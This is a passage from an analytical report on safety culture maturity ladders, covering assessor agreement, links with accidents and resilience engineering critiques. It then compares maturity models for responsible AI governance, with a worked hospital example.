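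The Dutch ladder could provide some of the data that Hale wanted. Its auditors return to the same companies, and its rules allow a company to skip levels. NEN could publish how many companies rose, stayed or fell at recertification without naming any of them. The figures would need careful interpretation, because a contractor whose contracts require only level 3 has little reason to apply for level 4.

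### How well assessors agree

Most publications on safety culture ladders are about building them. Goncalves Filho and Waterson classified 33 of the 41 publications they reviewed as mainly developing a model, four as applying one, two as validating one and two as testing reliability. Eleven of the 41 (27 per cent) reported some check of reliability, and 18 (44 per cent) reported no check of reliability or validity.

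Only one publication in the review compared different raters' grades as part of its evaluation. It was a 2007 project in which Fleming developed a way of measuring safety culture from site audits instead of questionnaires. It was also the only publication with evidence of reliability and all four kinds of validity. The review does not report how well the project's raters agreed.

A common substitute is Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows whether people who score high on one question also score high on the others. For a questionnaire with k questions, it is

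α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total scores).

Suppose two workers at the same depot answer 20 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. One chooses 4 every time, and the other chooses 2 every time. Each question has a variance of 2, so the 20 variances add up to 40. The workers' totals are 80 and 40, which have a variance of 800. Cronbach's alpha is 20/19 × (1 − 40/800), which is exactly 1, the highest possible score. The questionnaire is therefore perfectly consistent by this measure, even though the workers' ratings of the depot are two levels apart.

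Researchers often measure agreement between assessors with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two assessors each grade 20 sites, and each puts 5 at level 2, 10 at level 3 and 5 at level 4. If they graded at random in those proportions, they would agree on 37.5 per cent of the sites on average. If they actually agree on 14 sites, or 70 per cent, kappa is (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.52. Chance agreement is higher when most sites are at the same level, so a consultancy can report that its assessors agree on 80 per cent of sites even if they do little better than guessing.

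In Curti and colleagues' review, pairs of reviewers decided separately which articles deserved a closer reading and agreed with a kappa of 0.62, which the team described as substantial. Of the 17 studies they reviewed, 12 built a new or adapted ladder. Five of those 12 tested reliability, by methods such as Cronbach's alpha, and two also validated their model. Thus 29 per cent of the 17 studies tested reliability, compared with 27 per cent in the earlier review. The two reviews chose studies by different rules, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that testing has become much more common.

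The recent studies also come from different countries than the schemes that award levels. Six are from Indonesia, three from China and three from Brazil, and none is from Britain or the Netherlands. The Dutch ladder is used to decide who may work on a building site, so a study of how often its certification bodies agree would be much more useful to contractors than another new ladder.

*Safety culture maturity measurement methods* (Ayob, Che Hassan and Hamid, 2022) reviews 29 articles and finds that each industry developed or adapted its own ladder to suit its organizations and workers. This helps explain why the evidence accumulates so slowly. Adapting a ladder makes sense for a company that wants descriptions its staff will recognize, but each adapted ladder needs its own reliability test, because agreement between assessors on one set of descriptions is little evidence that they would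 agree on another.

Researchers agree fairly well on what to look at. Leadership and commitment appeared in 12 of the 17 studies that Curti and colleagues reviewed, and communication also appeared in 12. Imanudin's separate review of 17 articles also found that leadership and communication were the most frequent elements. Two assessors are therefore likely to ask a site about the same subjects, though they may still grade it differently.

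### Whether higher levels go with fewer accidents

Researchers can call a ladder valid without checking it against accident records. Of the publications that Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed, 14 checked face and content validity, meaning that experts or employees judged whether the descriptions looked right and covered the subject. Four checked whether the ladder agreed with similar measures (convergent validity), and two checked whether it differed from measures of other things. The reviewers say that future research could and should examine the link with accident data.

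In *Examining the relationship between safety culture maturity and safety performance*, Stemn, Bofinger and colleagues (2019) compared mines' incidence rates with maturity scores from self-reported ratings. The mines differed significantly on both measures. Self-rating weakens the study as evidence that a mature culture improves safety, because people at a mine with few accidents have good reason to think their culture is mature, whatever its actual effect.

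The same team also studied a single dimension, how well mines investigate incidents. For *Investigating the Maturity of Incident Investigations of the Ghanaian Mining Industry* (2019), they interviewed 41 investigators at five large gold mines in Ghana and built a framework with 20 elements. Mines with low incidence rates had higher maturity scores than those with high rates. Good investigations may prevent repeat accidents, but mines with fewer incidents may also have more time to investigate each one properly.

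The small number of mines further limits the evidence. The study had 41 interviews, but incidence rates are calculated per mine, so there are only five data points for comparing them with maturity. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.88 before a conventional test can distinguish it from chance. Chance also affects the injury counts, as in the earlier example of a site with 200 workers.

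For nuclear power, Imanudin cites Morrow and colleagues (2014), who found an empirical relationship between safety culture and safety performance in the US industry. Imanudin doesn't give the size of the relationship or say whether culture or performance came first. The citation is also a weak basis for any conclusion because Imanudin's review contains mistakes. Imanudin subtracts 11 duplicates from 58 articles and gets 37 instead of 47, and attributes Shell's Hearts and Minds programme to Fleming's ladder instead of Hudson and Parker's. If the relationship is real, it supports the general idea that culture matters for how well a plant runs, but it doesn't show that a plant on level 4 is safer than one on level 3.

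Much more research has compared safety climate questionnaire scores with accidents. It is relevant to the ladders because 16 of the publications in Goncalves Filho and Waterson's review used a questionnaire to apply the model. Cooper reviewed this research and accepted only studies that used recorded outcomes, not employees' own reports of their accidents. He counted 141 studies across several earlier reviews, of which only 12 (9 per cent) had tried to link climate to recorded outcomes. Some studies may have been counted more than once, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the share is clearly small.

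The results he collected are discouraging for anyone who uses a questionnaire to predict accidents:

- A study with 41,608 respondents in 19 industries first found that climate was related to injury rates, as measured by workers' compensation claims. When the researchers adjusted for how dangerous each industry was, the relationship disappeared.
- In a 2010 analysis that pooled earlier studies, past injuries predicted a workplace's climate scores better than climate scores predicted injuries.
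- A 2009 study found that climate was more strongly related to later incidents than to earlier ones, typically after about five months.
- In a 2003 study, the enterprises with the highest scores went on to have more accidents than the others, and those with no accidents had had the lowest scores.

The first result is a real example of what might explain DuPont's correlation across 64 industries. The second supports the doubt about the self-rated mines, since people seem to judge their safety culture partly by their accident history.

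Cooper argues that even the 2009 result does not show that climate prevents accidents. In his view, incidents fell because managers read the survey, set goals and fixed problems. He thinks the 2003 study supports him because it had no such follow-up. His explanation is possible, but it would be more convincing if someone had surveyed a group of sites, given the results to managers at only half of them, and compared accident counts between the two halves. The 2003 result could also come from honest reporting, because workers who trust their managers may report more of the accidents that happen.

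If the survey works mainly by prompting repairs, its value probably fades once managers have made them. A company that surveys its staff every two or three years would then know little about its current risk for most of the time between surveys. The survey can also be wrong when it is taken. According to Cooper, a climate assessment presented to the crew of the Deepwater Horizon a month before the rig exploded indicated that it had a strong safety culture.

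Cooper is not neutral. A behavioural safety firm published his review, although he says he worked as an independent researcher. He concludes that behavioural programmes and management systems are what reduce accidents, and recommends that companies put at least 80 per cent of their effort into these two areas, but he does not derive the figure from the size of their effects. The main analysis he cites for behavioural programmes is his own.

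He also applies a stricter standard to questionnaires than to the methods he prefers. He excludes several studies because they measured climate a few months before behaviour, but researchers have to measure one before the other to find out which causes which. His evidence for management systems includes a comparison of shipping incidents before and after an international safety code, and Chevron's own figures from 2004 to 2011. He mentions no comparison group for either, so other changes in shipping or at Chevron could explain the improvement.

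His general finding still has some independent support from a large study he cites. It covered 596 interventions to prevent accidents and found much stronger effects from changing people's surroundings than from trying to change their attitudes. If the management systems of the calculative level (level 3) prevent accidents and attitudes contribute little, the evidence for climbing to that level is stronger than the evidence for going beyond it, and Hale's question about stopping halfway is a serious one. Hudson would reply that workers at the upper levels prevent accidents that systems miss. A researcher could test this by taking companies in one industry with equally good systems, having outsiders grade how far managers and workers trust each other, and counting serious incidents over the following years.

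Software researchers have come closer to this design than safety researchers, but they counted defects, not accidents.

### Strength of support for the four claims

The ratings in this table are judgements about the evidence as a whole.

| Claim | Main evidence | Support | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: higher levels are better | Employees distinguish good features from bad, and health workers could agree on the order of many statements. | Fair for the claim that people prefer higher levels, weak for the claim that each level builds on the last | Sites where managers removed a lower-level practice, to see whether the higher ones survived |
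| Sequence: organizations cannot skip a level | Designers' reasoning, and a software record in which the scoring rule made skipping impossible | Very weak | Repeated visits that check the requirements of every level separately |
| Reliability: assessors agree | Eleven of 41 publications and 5 of 17 later studies tested some form of reliability, often with a questionnaire. | Weak | Two independent assessors at each site, with kappa published |
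| Validity: higher levels have fewer accidents | Self-rated mines, and climate surveys whose link with injuries is weak and may run from injuries to answers | Weak and mixed, though stronger for defects in software | Outside grades from one industry, followed by several years of accident records |

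## Objections from resilience engineering and Safety-II

Hale asked whether companies can climb a safety culture ladder. Other safety researchers think a ladder is the wrong model even if some companies do climb it. Many of them work in resilience engineering, the study of how organizations adapt to surprise and keep working, which took shape in the 2000s. One of its founders, Erik Hollnagel, coined the terms Safety-I and Safety-II.

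### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), written for people who work in health care, defines Safety-I as the view that safety means as few things as possible go wrong. After an accident, or when they spot a hazard, managers look for the device, procedure or person that failed or might fail, then correct the fault or add a barrier. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, Safety-I investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. In Safety-II, safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right.

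A doctor in an emergency department cannot read a fifty-page asthma guideline for every patient, so she uses the parts she thinks matter. This works on nearly every shift, and nobody records it. When it goes wrong one night, an investigator who compares the guideline (work-as-imagined) with what she did (work-as-done) will find a deviation and may tell her to follow the guideline. But she also deviated from it on the nights when nothing went wrong. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, so managers who forbid the adjustments will also lose some of the successes.

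Much of this criticism applies to the calculative level of the five-level ladder, with its procedures and statistics, and Hudson makes some of the same complaints about it. Resilience engineers might approve of his generative company, where workers write a few procedures themselves. They disagree with him more about the proactive level, where staff look for what could go wrong. Under Safety-II, staff would also study ordinary shifts on which nothing went wrong.

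Safety-II also has critics. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She is an aeronautics professor at MIT who edited one of the founding books of resilience engineering with Hollnagel in 2006. Her *Safety III* (2026) treats Safety-II as the opposite of systems engineering and points out that radiotherapy departments already use modern safety engineering with success. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper against the wider group of ideas that includes Safety-II, says that its author knows of no earlier academic challenge to them, which overlooks Leveson.

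Hollnagel and colleagues are more moderate than their slogans suggest. They want managers to combine Safety-I and Safety-II, and they think that well-engineered industries such as aviation and manufacturing need few adjustments. Four objections to ladders do not depend on how this dispute is resolved, and several come from people who do not use Hollnagel's terms.

### Drift towards the boundary

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought this explained very little. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) traces the accident to decisions in several organizations. Managers had moved the ship to a route with an unsuitable berth and pressed crews to save time. Lorries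 were overweight, and the ship carried too many passengers. Each decision made sense to the people who took it, and none of them could see what the others were doing.

His general argument runs as follows:

1. Rules leave people many ways of doing a job.
2. People try variations and keep those that take less effort, while managers favour those that cost less.
3. A hazardous operation has several defences, so when one of them lapses, nothing visible happens.
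4. Work therefore moves towards the limit of what is safe, until some ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident.

Safety culture campaigns counter the pressures that wear down a company's defences, but only while the campaigns last. Rasmussen writes that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end". Extra safety margins do not solve the problem either, because he expects people to use them up, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. If he is right, a company that reaches level 4 cannot consider the work done, because the pressures on its defences continue.

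Lapsed safety checks may go unnoticed because accidents remain rare. If a fuel terminal has four independent checks against overfilling its tanks, and each has a 10 per cent chance a year of lapsing unseen, the chance that all four still work after three years is 28 per cent (0.9 to the power of 12). The chance that all four have lapsed is only about 0.5 per cent. Most such terminals will have lost at least one check, but almost none will have had a spill. The chance of losing all four is higher if one round of cost-cutting affects them all. Dutch auditors return every year and may catch a lapse, though the cheaper assessments leave them little time to look.

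The standard can also change. *Safer Healthcare* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016) gives the example of stroke. Few hospitals in 2005 had incidents of late treatment, because nobody had yet set a standard for early treatment. By 2015, it counted as a failure if a patient did not reach care within three hours. A hospital that worked exactly as before would have had more incidents and might have got a lower grade.

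Hudson can answer part of this objection. He has always said that companies slip back, and a scale can be useful for something that goes up and down. Rasmussen includes culture campaigns in his diagram of these pressures, so he does not dismiss them. But the relapses Hudson describes follow a manager's departure or a decision that the problem is solved, and drift can happen without either. Goncalves Filho and Waterson also think that ladders suggest steady progress, when employees' beliefs about safety may relapse within a short time.

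Nobody knows how fast organizations drift. Rasmussen relies on court reports of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which would not cover a company that felt the same pressures but did not drift. His remedy, which does not depend on the speed, is to let people see the limit of safe operation and practise working near it. On the *Herald*, a light on the bridge could have shown the captain that the doors were open, but managers had refused when the company's captains asked for one.

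### Fishing boats and airliners

Designers of maturity ladders usually describe one best condition for every organization, whereas Vincent and Amalberti describe three approaches to safety that suit different kinds of work.

| | Ultra-adaptive | High-reliability | Ultra-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Taking risks is part of the job. | The job carries risks, and teams manage them. | The organization keeps people away from risk. |
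| Who has the power | The individual expert | The group | Regulators and supervisors |
| Training | Newcomers work beside experts. | Teams rehearse flexible routines. | Teams practise set procedures, including those for emergencies. |
| Examples | Deep-sea fishing, trauma care | Firefighting, merchant shipping, scheduled surgery | Civil aviation, nuclear power, blood transfusion |

Airlines grounded their aircraft when a volcano in Iceland threw ash over Europe in 2010. But a fishing skipper who waited for perfect conditions would miss the most valuable catch, and his business depends on going out. Skippers still care about safety, and told researchers that they would like a system to prevent collisions in poor visibility, though partly so that they could trawl more freely.

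According to Vincent and Amalberti, the best and worst operators within one trade differ in safety by a factor of about 10. Fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing vary by a factor of 4 among French shipowners and by 9 worldwide. In aviation, the accident rate ranged from 0.63 per million departures in Western countries to 7.41 in African ones. Adopting a different approach to safety can bring much larger gains, but a company can seldom do that alone. The chemical industry changed its approach after the toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 and the European directive that followed in 1982. A fishing company that rose from the bottom to the top of a maturity ladder might become ten times safer and still be far more dangerous than a poorly run airline.

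Hudson's grid expects more procedures from calculative companies than from generative ones, which it ranks higher. On that entry alone, an airline, with its detailed procedures and interchangeable crews, would be calculative, while a fishing crew with a handful of rules and a great deal of freedom could pass for generative, even though fishing has one of the worst accident records of any trade. An assessor would look at other entries too, and an airline would probably do well on learning from incidents. But a manager would be wrong to simplify an airline's cockpit checklists on the basis of the procedures entry.

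Amalberti made a related argument in 2001, that once a transport system has roughly one catastrophic accident in ten million operations, more reporting, checking and regulation bring little further gain and can make the system too rigid to handle surprises. Elvik applies this argument to Norway's railways, which often go a year without a passenger death, and asks whether operators then lack the information they need to improve, or lose interest. Hollnagel and colleagues make a similar point about public health systems, which are less safe. Some have over 2,000 policies in force, and staff who tried to follow all of them all the time would bring the system to a halt. These arguments make it plausible that extra rules can do harm, but a regulator cannot tell from them when the harm begins.

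The same people may also need different approaches at different times. Fighter pilots follow procedures closely in peacetime and improvise in war, and some keep their wartime habits when they return. An emergency surgery team may work as a well-prepared group on a Tuesday morning but have to rely on individual skill on a Sunday night, when it is short of senior staff and laboratory support. Anyone grading the team would need to specify which conditions the grade covers.

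Defenders of ladders have two good replies. First, Vincent and Amalberti do not treat the three approaches as equally safe. They accept that another approach may be intrinsically safer but impossible in the circumstances, and they say that even the most adaptive clinical team needs a core of reliably followed procedures. This gives some support to Hudson's view that generative companies keep their basic systems, but not to his view that those systems must come first. Second, designers can rewrite the descriptions for each industry, as the Manchester researchers did for pharmacies. Goncalves Filho and Waterson count this flexibility as a strength. But if an airline and a fishing fleet use different descriptions, a level 4 in one has no clear relation to a level 4 in the other.

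### Snorre Alpha and the single grade

In 2003 researchers surveyed the safety culture of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. In November 2004 gas from a well blew out beneath it. The gas did not ignite and nobody died, but two investigations, one of them by Norway's petroleum safety regulator, treated the blowout as very serious. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compares the survey with the investigators' reports. The two accounts differed so much that he came to doubt the predictive value of such assessments.

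At least three things could explain the difference between the survey and the investigation. The survey may have recorded what people said they valued and missed what they took for granted. The platform may have changed in the meantime. Or the investigators may have judged the crew more harshly because they knew about the blowout. In the first two cases, the survey gave managers no useful warning. In the third, the survey may have been accurate and the blowout partly bad luck. We cannot tell from one platform which explanation is correct.

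Antonsen compared two methods, but the same difficulty arises with two groups of people. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, lists three views of organizational culture. On the integration view, an organization has one culture. On the differentiation view, it has several subcultures, such as those of drillers, caterers and office staff. On the fragmentation view, people are constantly making sense of what happens, and little of what they share is permanent. A single maturity level for a whole company is meaningful only if the integration view is roughly right.

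Differences in power make this problem worse. Goncalves Filho and Waterson report an argument by Henriqson and colleagues that safety culture researchers tend to treat safety as a shared norm, and so overlook conflicts between employees and managers. For example, a crane operator and his foreman may both agree on a form that anyone on the site can stop an unsafe lift. The foreman believes it, but the operator ticks the box because the foreman will see the form, and he knows that the last man to stop a lift got no overtime for a month. An assessor would see their matching answers as evidence of a shared value.

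Guldenmund thinks "safety" and "culture" fit together badly for a different reason. Anthropologists try to describe cultures without ranking them, because a group's habits show how it has adapted to its surroundings, but nobody is neutral about accidents. In his account, the staged hierarchy is one way researchers have tried to combine safety and culture. He also says that whether anyone can reach its last stage depends mainly on what the researcher believes. A crew that hides its near misses from a manager who punishes people has adapted sensibly, but a low rating would reflect the hiding and not the reason for it. He suggests changing some of the circumstances and repeatedly showing people that the change makes them safer, expecting their beliefs to follow.

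Users of ladders can address the objection about subcultures by grading groups separately and, like Britain's rail regulator, not combining the results. They can also check a ladder against other evidence. In a case study of a service company, Guldenmund compared the Hearts and Minds results with those from a questionnaire, focus groups, interviews and observations. The objection about power is harder to address, because somebody still decides whom to invite and who will see the answers.

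### When culture becomes the cause

Hollnagel and colleagues write that when a new sort of accident does not fit the known causes, investigators add a new type of cause, as they did with metal fatigue, then human error, and later safety culture. Reiman and Rollenhagen, like Sidney Dekker, argue that a preoccupation with culture has drawn attention away from how whole systems produce accidents. Goncalves Filho and Waterson summarize their work and quote Hale, who compares safety culture to "accident proneness", the belief, common in the early twentieth century, that some workers have accidents because of their personalities. That belief gave employers a reason to dismiss those workers and leave machines unguarded.

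The argument is that after an accident, almost any decision can look like a sign of a bad culture, so culture always seems to explain what happened. Investigators tend to stop looking once they have an explanation. The obvious remedy for a bad culture is to work on people's attitudes, and companies have a reason to prefer this because it usually costs less than rebuilding a plant. Maturity ladders reinforce that preference because they mostly describe how people talk, report and behave.

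Some evidence comes from Norway, which wrote "health, safety and environment culture" into its petroleum regulations in 2001. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) finds that the term might lead accident investigators to stop looking for causes too early. When reports described widespread rule-breaking as poor culture, companies may have responded by enforcing the rules more strictly. *Regulating the Intangible* is more favourable, finding that the regulator and companies in the same industry became better able to deal with informal and systemic aspects of safety. Both accounts may be true, since the term can improve general discussions of culture between a regulator and a company while also allowing an investigator with a deadline to settle for "poor culture" as an explanation.

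On most ladders, blaming workers is a sign of a low level. Managers who take that seriously will blame workers less, but they may then blame "the culture" or a colleague's lack of commitment and still not look at the equipment. In the case of the *Herald*, a frank workshop on communication would very likely have brought out that captains had asked, without success, for a light showing whether the doors were closed. But Hudson's grid has no entry on whether a ship should be able to leave port with its doors open.

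Vincent and Amalberti describe an improvement that a workshop on attitudes would probably miss. In many hospitals the same team performs planned and emergency operations on the same day, so emergencies disrupt the planned work and also get too little attention. Separate teams would make both run more steadily. A hospital could make this change at any level of a maturity ladder, without first improving anyone's attitude. Cooper cites a large study of accident prevention that also favoured changing people's surroundings.

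### The critics' own grids

Defenders say that every model simplifies, and that managers will use this one. Goncalves Filho and Waterson borrow a distinction between "hot" media, which are full of data and need little from the audience, and "cool" media, which people have to complete for themselves. A questionnaire is hot and a ladder is cool, so staff who work through a ladder together may learn why they hold an attitude and feel that the conclusions are theirs. This is a fair defence of using a ladder in a workshop, but it doesn't apply to a client who only reads the level on a certificate.

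Resilience researchers have built graded tools too. Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid covers four abilities: responding to events, monitoring what is going on, learning from experience and anticipating what may come. Staff answer questions on each ability, grade the answers from missing to excellent, and plot the grades on a star-shaped chart that shows where the organization is strong and weak. Hollnagel wants an organization to repeat the exercise and compare the results with its own earlier ones. The grid has no overall level and no fixed order for developing the abilities, so it avoids much of what his colleagues dislike in ladders. It still relies on people grading their own workplace, and it needs the reliability tests that most ladders lack.

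*A maturity model for resilient safety culture development in construction companies* (2022) is much closer to an ordinary ladder. It describes 19 aspects at each of five levels. Its designers took the form from the software industry's capability model and checked it with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. They recommend it for benchmarking. They also say that a resilient safety culture creates an "ultrasafe" organization, while Vincent and Amalberti put reliance on resilience and the ultra-safe approach at opposite ends of a scale, a conflict that agreement among experts does not resolve.

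The objections therefore cannot rule out grading itself. How serious they are depends on what people use the grade for, and the table gives a judgement for each use.

| Objection | Workshop discussion | Improvement plan | Certificate or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drifts | Slight, if the group meets again | Serious, if the plan ends when the company reaches its target | Serious, because the certificate may outlast what auditors saw |
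| No single best end point | Moderate, since the group may aim for a description that does not suit its work | Serious | Serious between different kinds of work, less so within one trade |
| An organization is not one thing | Slight, because the disagreements are worth discussing | Moderate, if the plan treats every group alike | Serious, because the buyer sees one number |
| Attention moves from design to attitudes | Serious | Serious | Serious |

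Only the last objection applies to every use of a maturity ladder. A group working through the grid will talk about the subjects in it. Even a group that is honest, meets often, grades each shift separately and ignores the total will not discuss the relief valve unless somebody raises it. At the end of each topic, a facilitator could ask what the company could change in the equipment or the schedule so that nobody had to be careful there. But six fitters and a supervisor cannot approve a new valve, so somebody with a budget has to be in the room, and some of the fitters may then say less.

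## Maturity models for responsible AI governance

"Responsible AI" is a loose term for building and using AI without treating people unfairly, leaking their data or harming them in other ways. Maturity models for responsible AI cover the technology somewhat more directly than safety culture ladders do. A group that grades a plant on a safety culture ladder may never discuss its relief valves, whereas these maturity models include entries on how an organization tests its AI systems and what safeguards it adds. Most of the other entries concern policies, roles and documents, and few concern culture. For example, *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) puts only support from senior executives and staff training under "leadership and culture".

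### Microsoft's 24 dimensions

The model closest to a safety culture ladder is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023), which describes 24 dimensions at five levels: latent, emerging, developing, realizing and leading. Five dimensions cover the organization as a whole, including its AI policy and its leaders' priorities. Ten cover how teams work, including whether they see any value in responsible AI, and nine cover tasks such as measuring risks. On monitoring, for instance, a latent team waits for users to complain, an emerging team mainly checks that the system is fast and available, and a realizing team also looks for unfair results and unforeseen failures.

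In 47 interviews, the researchers asked AI practitioners and responsible AI specialists to describe more and less mature work they had seen. They then developed the levels with 56 experts inside Microsoft. Unlike Hudson's group, they drew their dimensions from the interviews, but their own field may have influenced the choice. They work in user experience research, and two of the 24 dimensions cover how much other professions value user experience staff and how well those staff understand AI.

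Leaders and teams grade the organization separately, and Vorvoreanu and colleagues treat disagreement between them as a sign of room for improvement. They advise against averaging the dimensions, because a 5 for tools does not have the same effect as a 5 for leadership. They also advise against using the grades to punish anyone, and say that level 5 may not suit every organization. A team must still meet all the criteria of one level before it moves to the next. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025) presents the same 24 dimensions as "an initial step" towards a maturity model, a more modest claim than the 2023 title.

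### Scoring against the NIST framework

Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, object that earlier AI maturity models assume one route to good governance. Some expect a company to write policies first and act on them later. A startup told the researchers that it already had good practices but no written policies, and feared that a grade would hide this. The researchers also point out that technology companies designed many of the models while lobbying over what regulators should require.

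Dotan and colleagues based their maturity model on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four parts: *map* (learn what the risks are), *measure*, *manage* and *govern*. They turned these into 60 statements under nine topics. An evaluator can score every statement or only the topics, and skips any that do not yet apply to the system.

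The evaluator rates each item low, medium or high on three metrics, which count as 1, 2 and 3 points:

- *Coverage* is how much of the relevant NIST guidance the organization follows.
- *Robustness* is how regular, systematic and well resourced the work is.
- *Input diversity* is how many kinds of people, inside and outside the organization, contribute to it.

A total of 3 points gives a score of 1, 4 or 5 points give 2, 6 or 7 give 3, 8 give 4, and 9 give 5. For example, a bank might have trained staff who test its loan software every month for bias and security problems, but not for privacy, and who consult nobody outside their team. On the topic of measuring risk, the bank might get medium for coverage, high for robustness and low for input diversity, which adds up to 6 points and a score of 3.

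Of the 27 possible combinations of ratings, 13 give a score of 3 and only one gives a 5, so companies with quite different weaknesses often get the same score. Evaluators therefore have to write down their evidence, which is more useful to a manager than the number. They can also average the scores for each of the four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. A company that scores high on *govern* and low on the other three may have policies that nobody follows.

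Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" in how evaluators apply their guidelines, and consider some subjectivity useful because it prompts people to explain their judgements. That is reasonable for a company trying to find its own weaknesses, but it is a serious drawback for an investor comparing two companies. The researchers mention investors among those who need a way to evaluate organizations.

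### A thousand companies grade themselves

In February and March 2024, Reuel and colleagues, from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture, used their model to survey 1,000 companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A senior manager answered for each company, which received two scores out of 100.

For the organizational score, the manager chose the closest of five descriptions, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, for components such as risk management and staff training. The operational score covered specific measures, such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A measure earned 100 points if the company required it for all relevant systems and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged the points to get each score.

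Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2025), the published version of the paper, gives the share of companies at each level.

| Level | Score | Organizational | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0 to 12.5 | 0% | 9.3% |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3. Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| 4. Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5. Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

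Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies plan better than they carry out their plans. They are probably right, but their scoring rules exaggerate the gap. A company that is still introducing a plan to monitor its systems gets 50 points for that component, and one still introducing a risk management framework gets 75, but one still introducing red teaming gets none.

Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* (2024) later sorted the companies in the same survey into four stages, using a combined measure that also included their handling of generative AI. It placed 8 per cent at the first stage, 78 per cent at the second, 14 per cent at the third and none at the top. The two scales can give opposite impressions of the same companies, since 86 per cent are in the bottom two of Accenture's four stages but 72 per cent are in the top two of the five levels on the earlier paper's organizational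 scale.

Both results rely on managers' reports about their own companies, and the researchers warn that such reports tend to be too positive. BCG, another consulting firm, found some support for this warning when it asked executives how far their organizations had got with responsible AI, then asked them 21 detailed questions. About 55 per cent of the organizations had rated themselves higher than their detailed answers justified. Because the same executives gave the detailed answers, BCG's own assessments may also have been too high.

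### McKinsey's yearly survey

There seems to be no published count of which maturity model is most widely used. A strong candidate for 2025 and 2026 is McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Model, which the consulting firm uses in a yearly survey. About 500 organizations answered the survey for *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) between December 2025 and January 2026. The model has four levels and five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and the control of agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence.

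McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the average score rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition had four dimensions and lacked one for agentic AI. The agentic AI dimension was among the weakest in 2026, so leaving it out would probably make the rise look slightly larger. A different mix of respondents could also change the average in either direction.

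McKinsey also reports that organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 for those without one. The model grades governance, which presumably includes having an owner, so the gap is at least partly built into the score and is limited evidence for appointing one.

### One hospital on two models

Suppose a large hospital buys an AI system that sorts patients arriving in its emergency department by urgency. The chief executive leads the hospital's work on responsible AI and has given a team a long-term budget for it. The team completes a standard risk assessment for every AI system but does not consult nurses or patients. For this one, it accepted the supplier's figure for overall accuracy. The IT department checks that the system is running and responds quickly. The nurses were trained before they started using the system, and they see the risk forms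 as paperwork that does nothing for patients.

| What the hospital does | Level on Reuel and colleagues' model | Level on Microsoft's model |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive leads and funds the work | Sponsorship: 4 | Leadership and culture: 4 |
| The team assesses risks without asking nurses or patients | Risk identification: 4 | Identifying risks: 3 |
| The team relies on the supplier's accuracy figure | No organizational component | Measuring risks: 1 |
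| IT staff check speed and availability | Monitoring: 2 | Monitoring risks: 2 |
| Nurses see the forms as a burden | No question | Teams valuing responsible AI: 2 |
| **Overall** | **4** | **None, because the designers advise against averaging** |

Suppose the hospital is also at level 4 for governance, risk management, cybersecurity and training, and at level 3 for reducing risks. Its average organizational score is then 65.6 points, which is level 4, "managed". The Capability Maturity Model requires every area to pass, so the hospital's monitoring would keep it at level 2. Microsoft's model has no total score, but it shows the chief executive that nobody has measured the risks to patients.

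Microsoft's model also has no dimension for buying a system, because its designers wrote it for companies that build AI. A hospital that buys its AI can do little with the entry on when in development a team starts user research. Reuel and colleagues ask seven questions about purchasing, including whether the buyer requires suppliers to document the limits of their systems.

The hospital's operational score is less trustworthy, because Reuel and colleagues ask only about measures for risks that the respondent called relevant. Suppose the hospital names only privacy and security, because its managers think reliability and fairness are the supplier's job. The survey has 11 measures for privacy and security, and the hospital has 7 fully in place, so it scores 64 and is at level 4. If it also named reliability and fairness, it would face 11 more measures. With none of those in place, it would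 score 32 and drop to level 2, even though its risks had not changed.

Suppose the system underrates the urgency of older patients whose heart attacks cause tiredness instead of chest pain. The nurses notice and often overrule it, but nobody records the overrides. A grade on either maturity model would not show how many patients the system had misclassified. The hospital could find out in about three months by counting the patients in each age group whom the system rated non-urgent but who needed intensive care within a day.

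### Agreement between graders, and incidents

None of these four models has a published test of whether independent graders agree. Vorvoreanu and colleagues planned to try theirs with Microsoft teams, and Dotan and colleagues planned to record how evaluators use theirs, which would be a good start. Reuel and colleagues had one respondent per company, so they had no second grade to compare. The BCG result comes closest to such a test, but it compares two kinds of answer from the same person.

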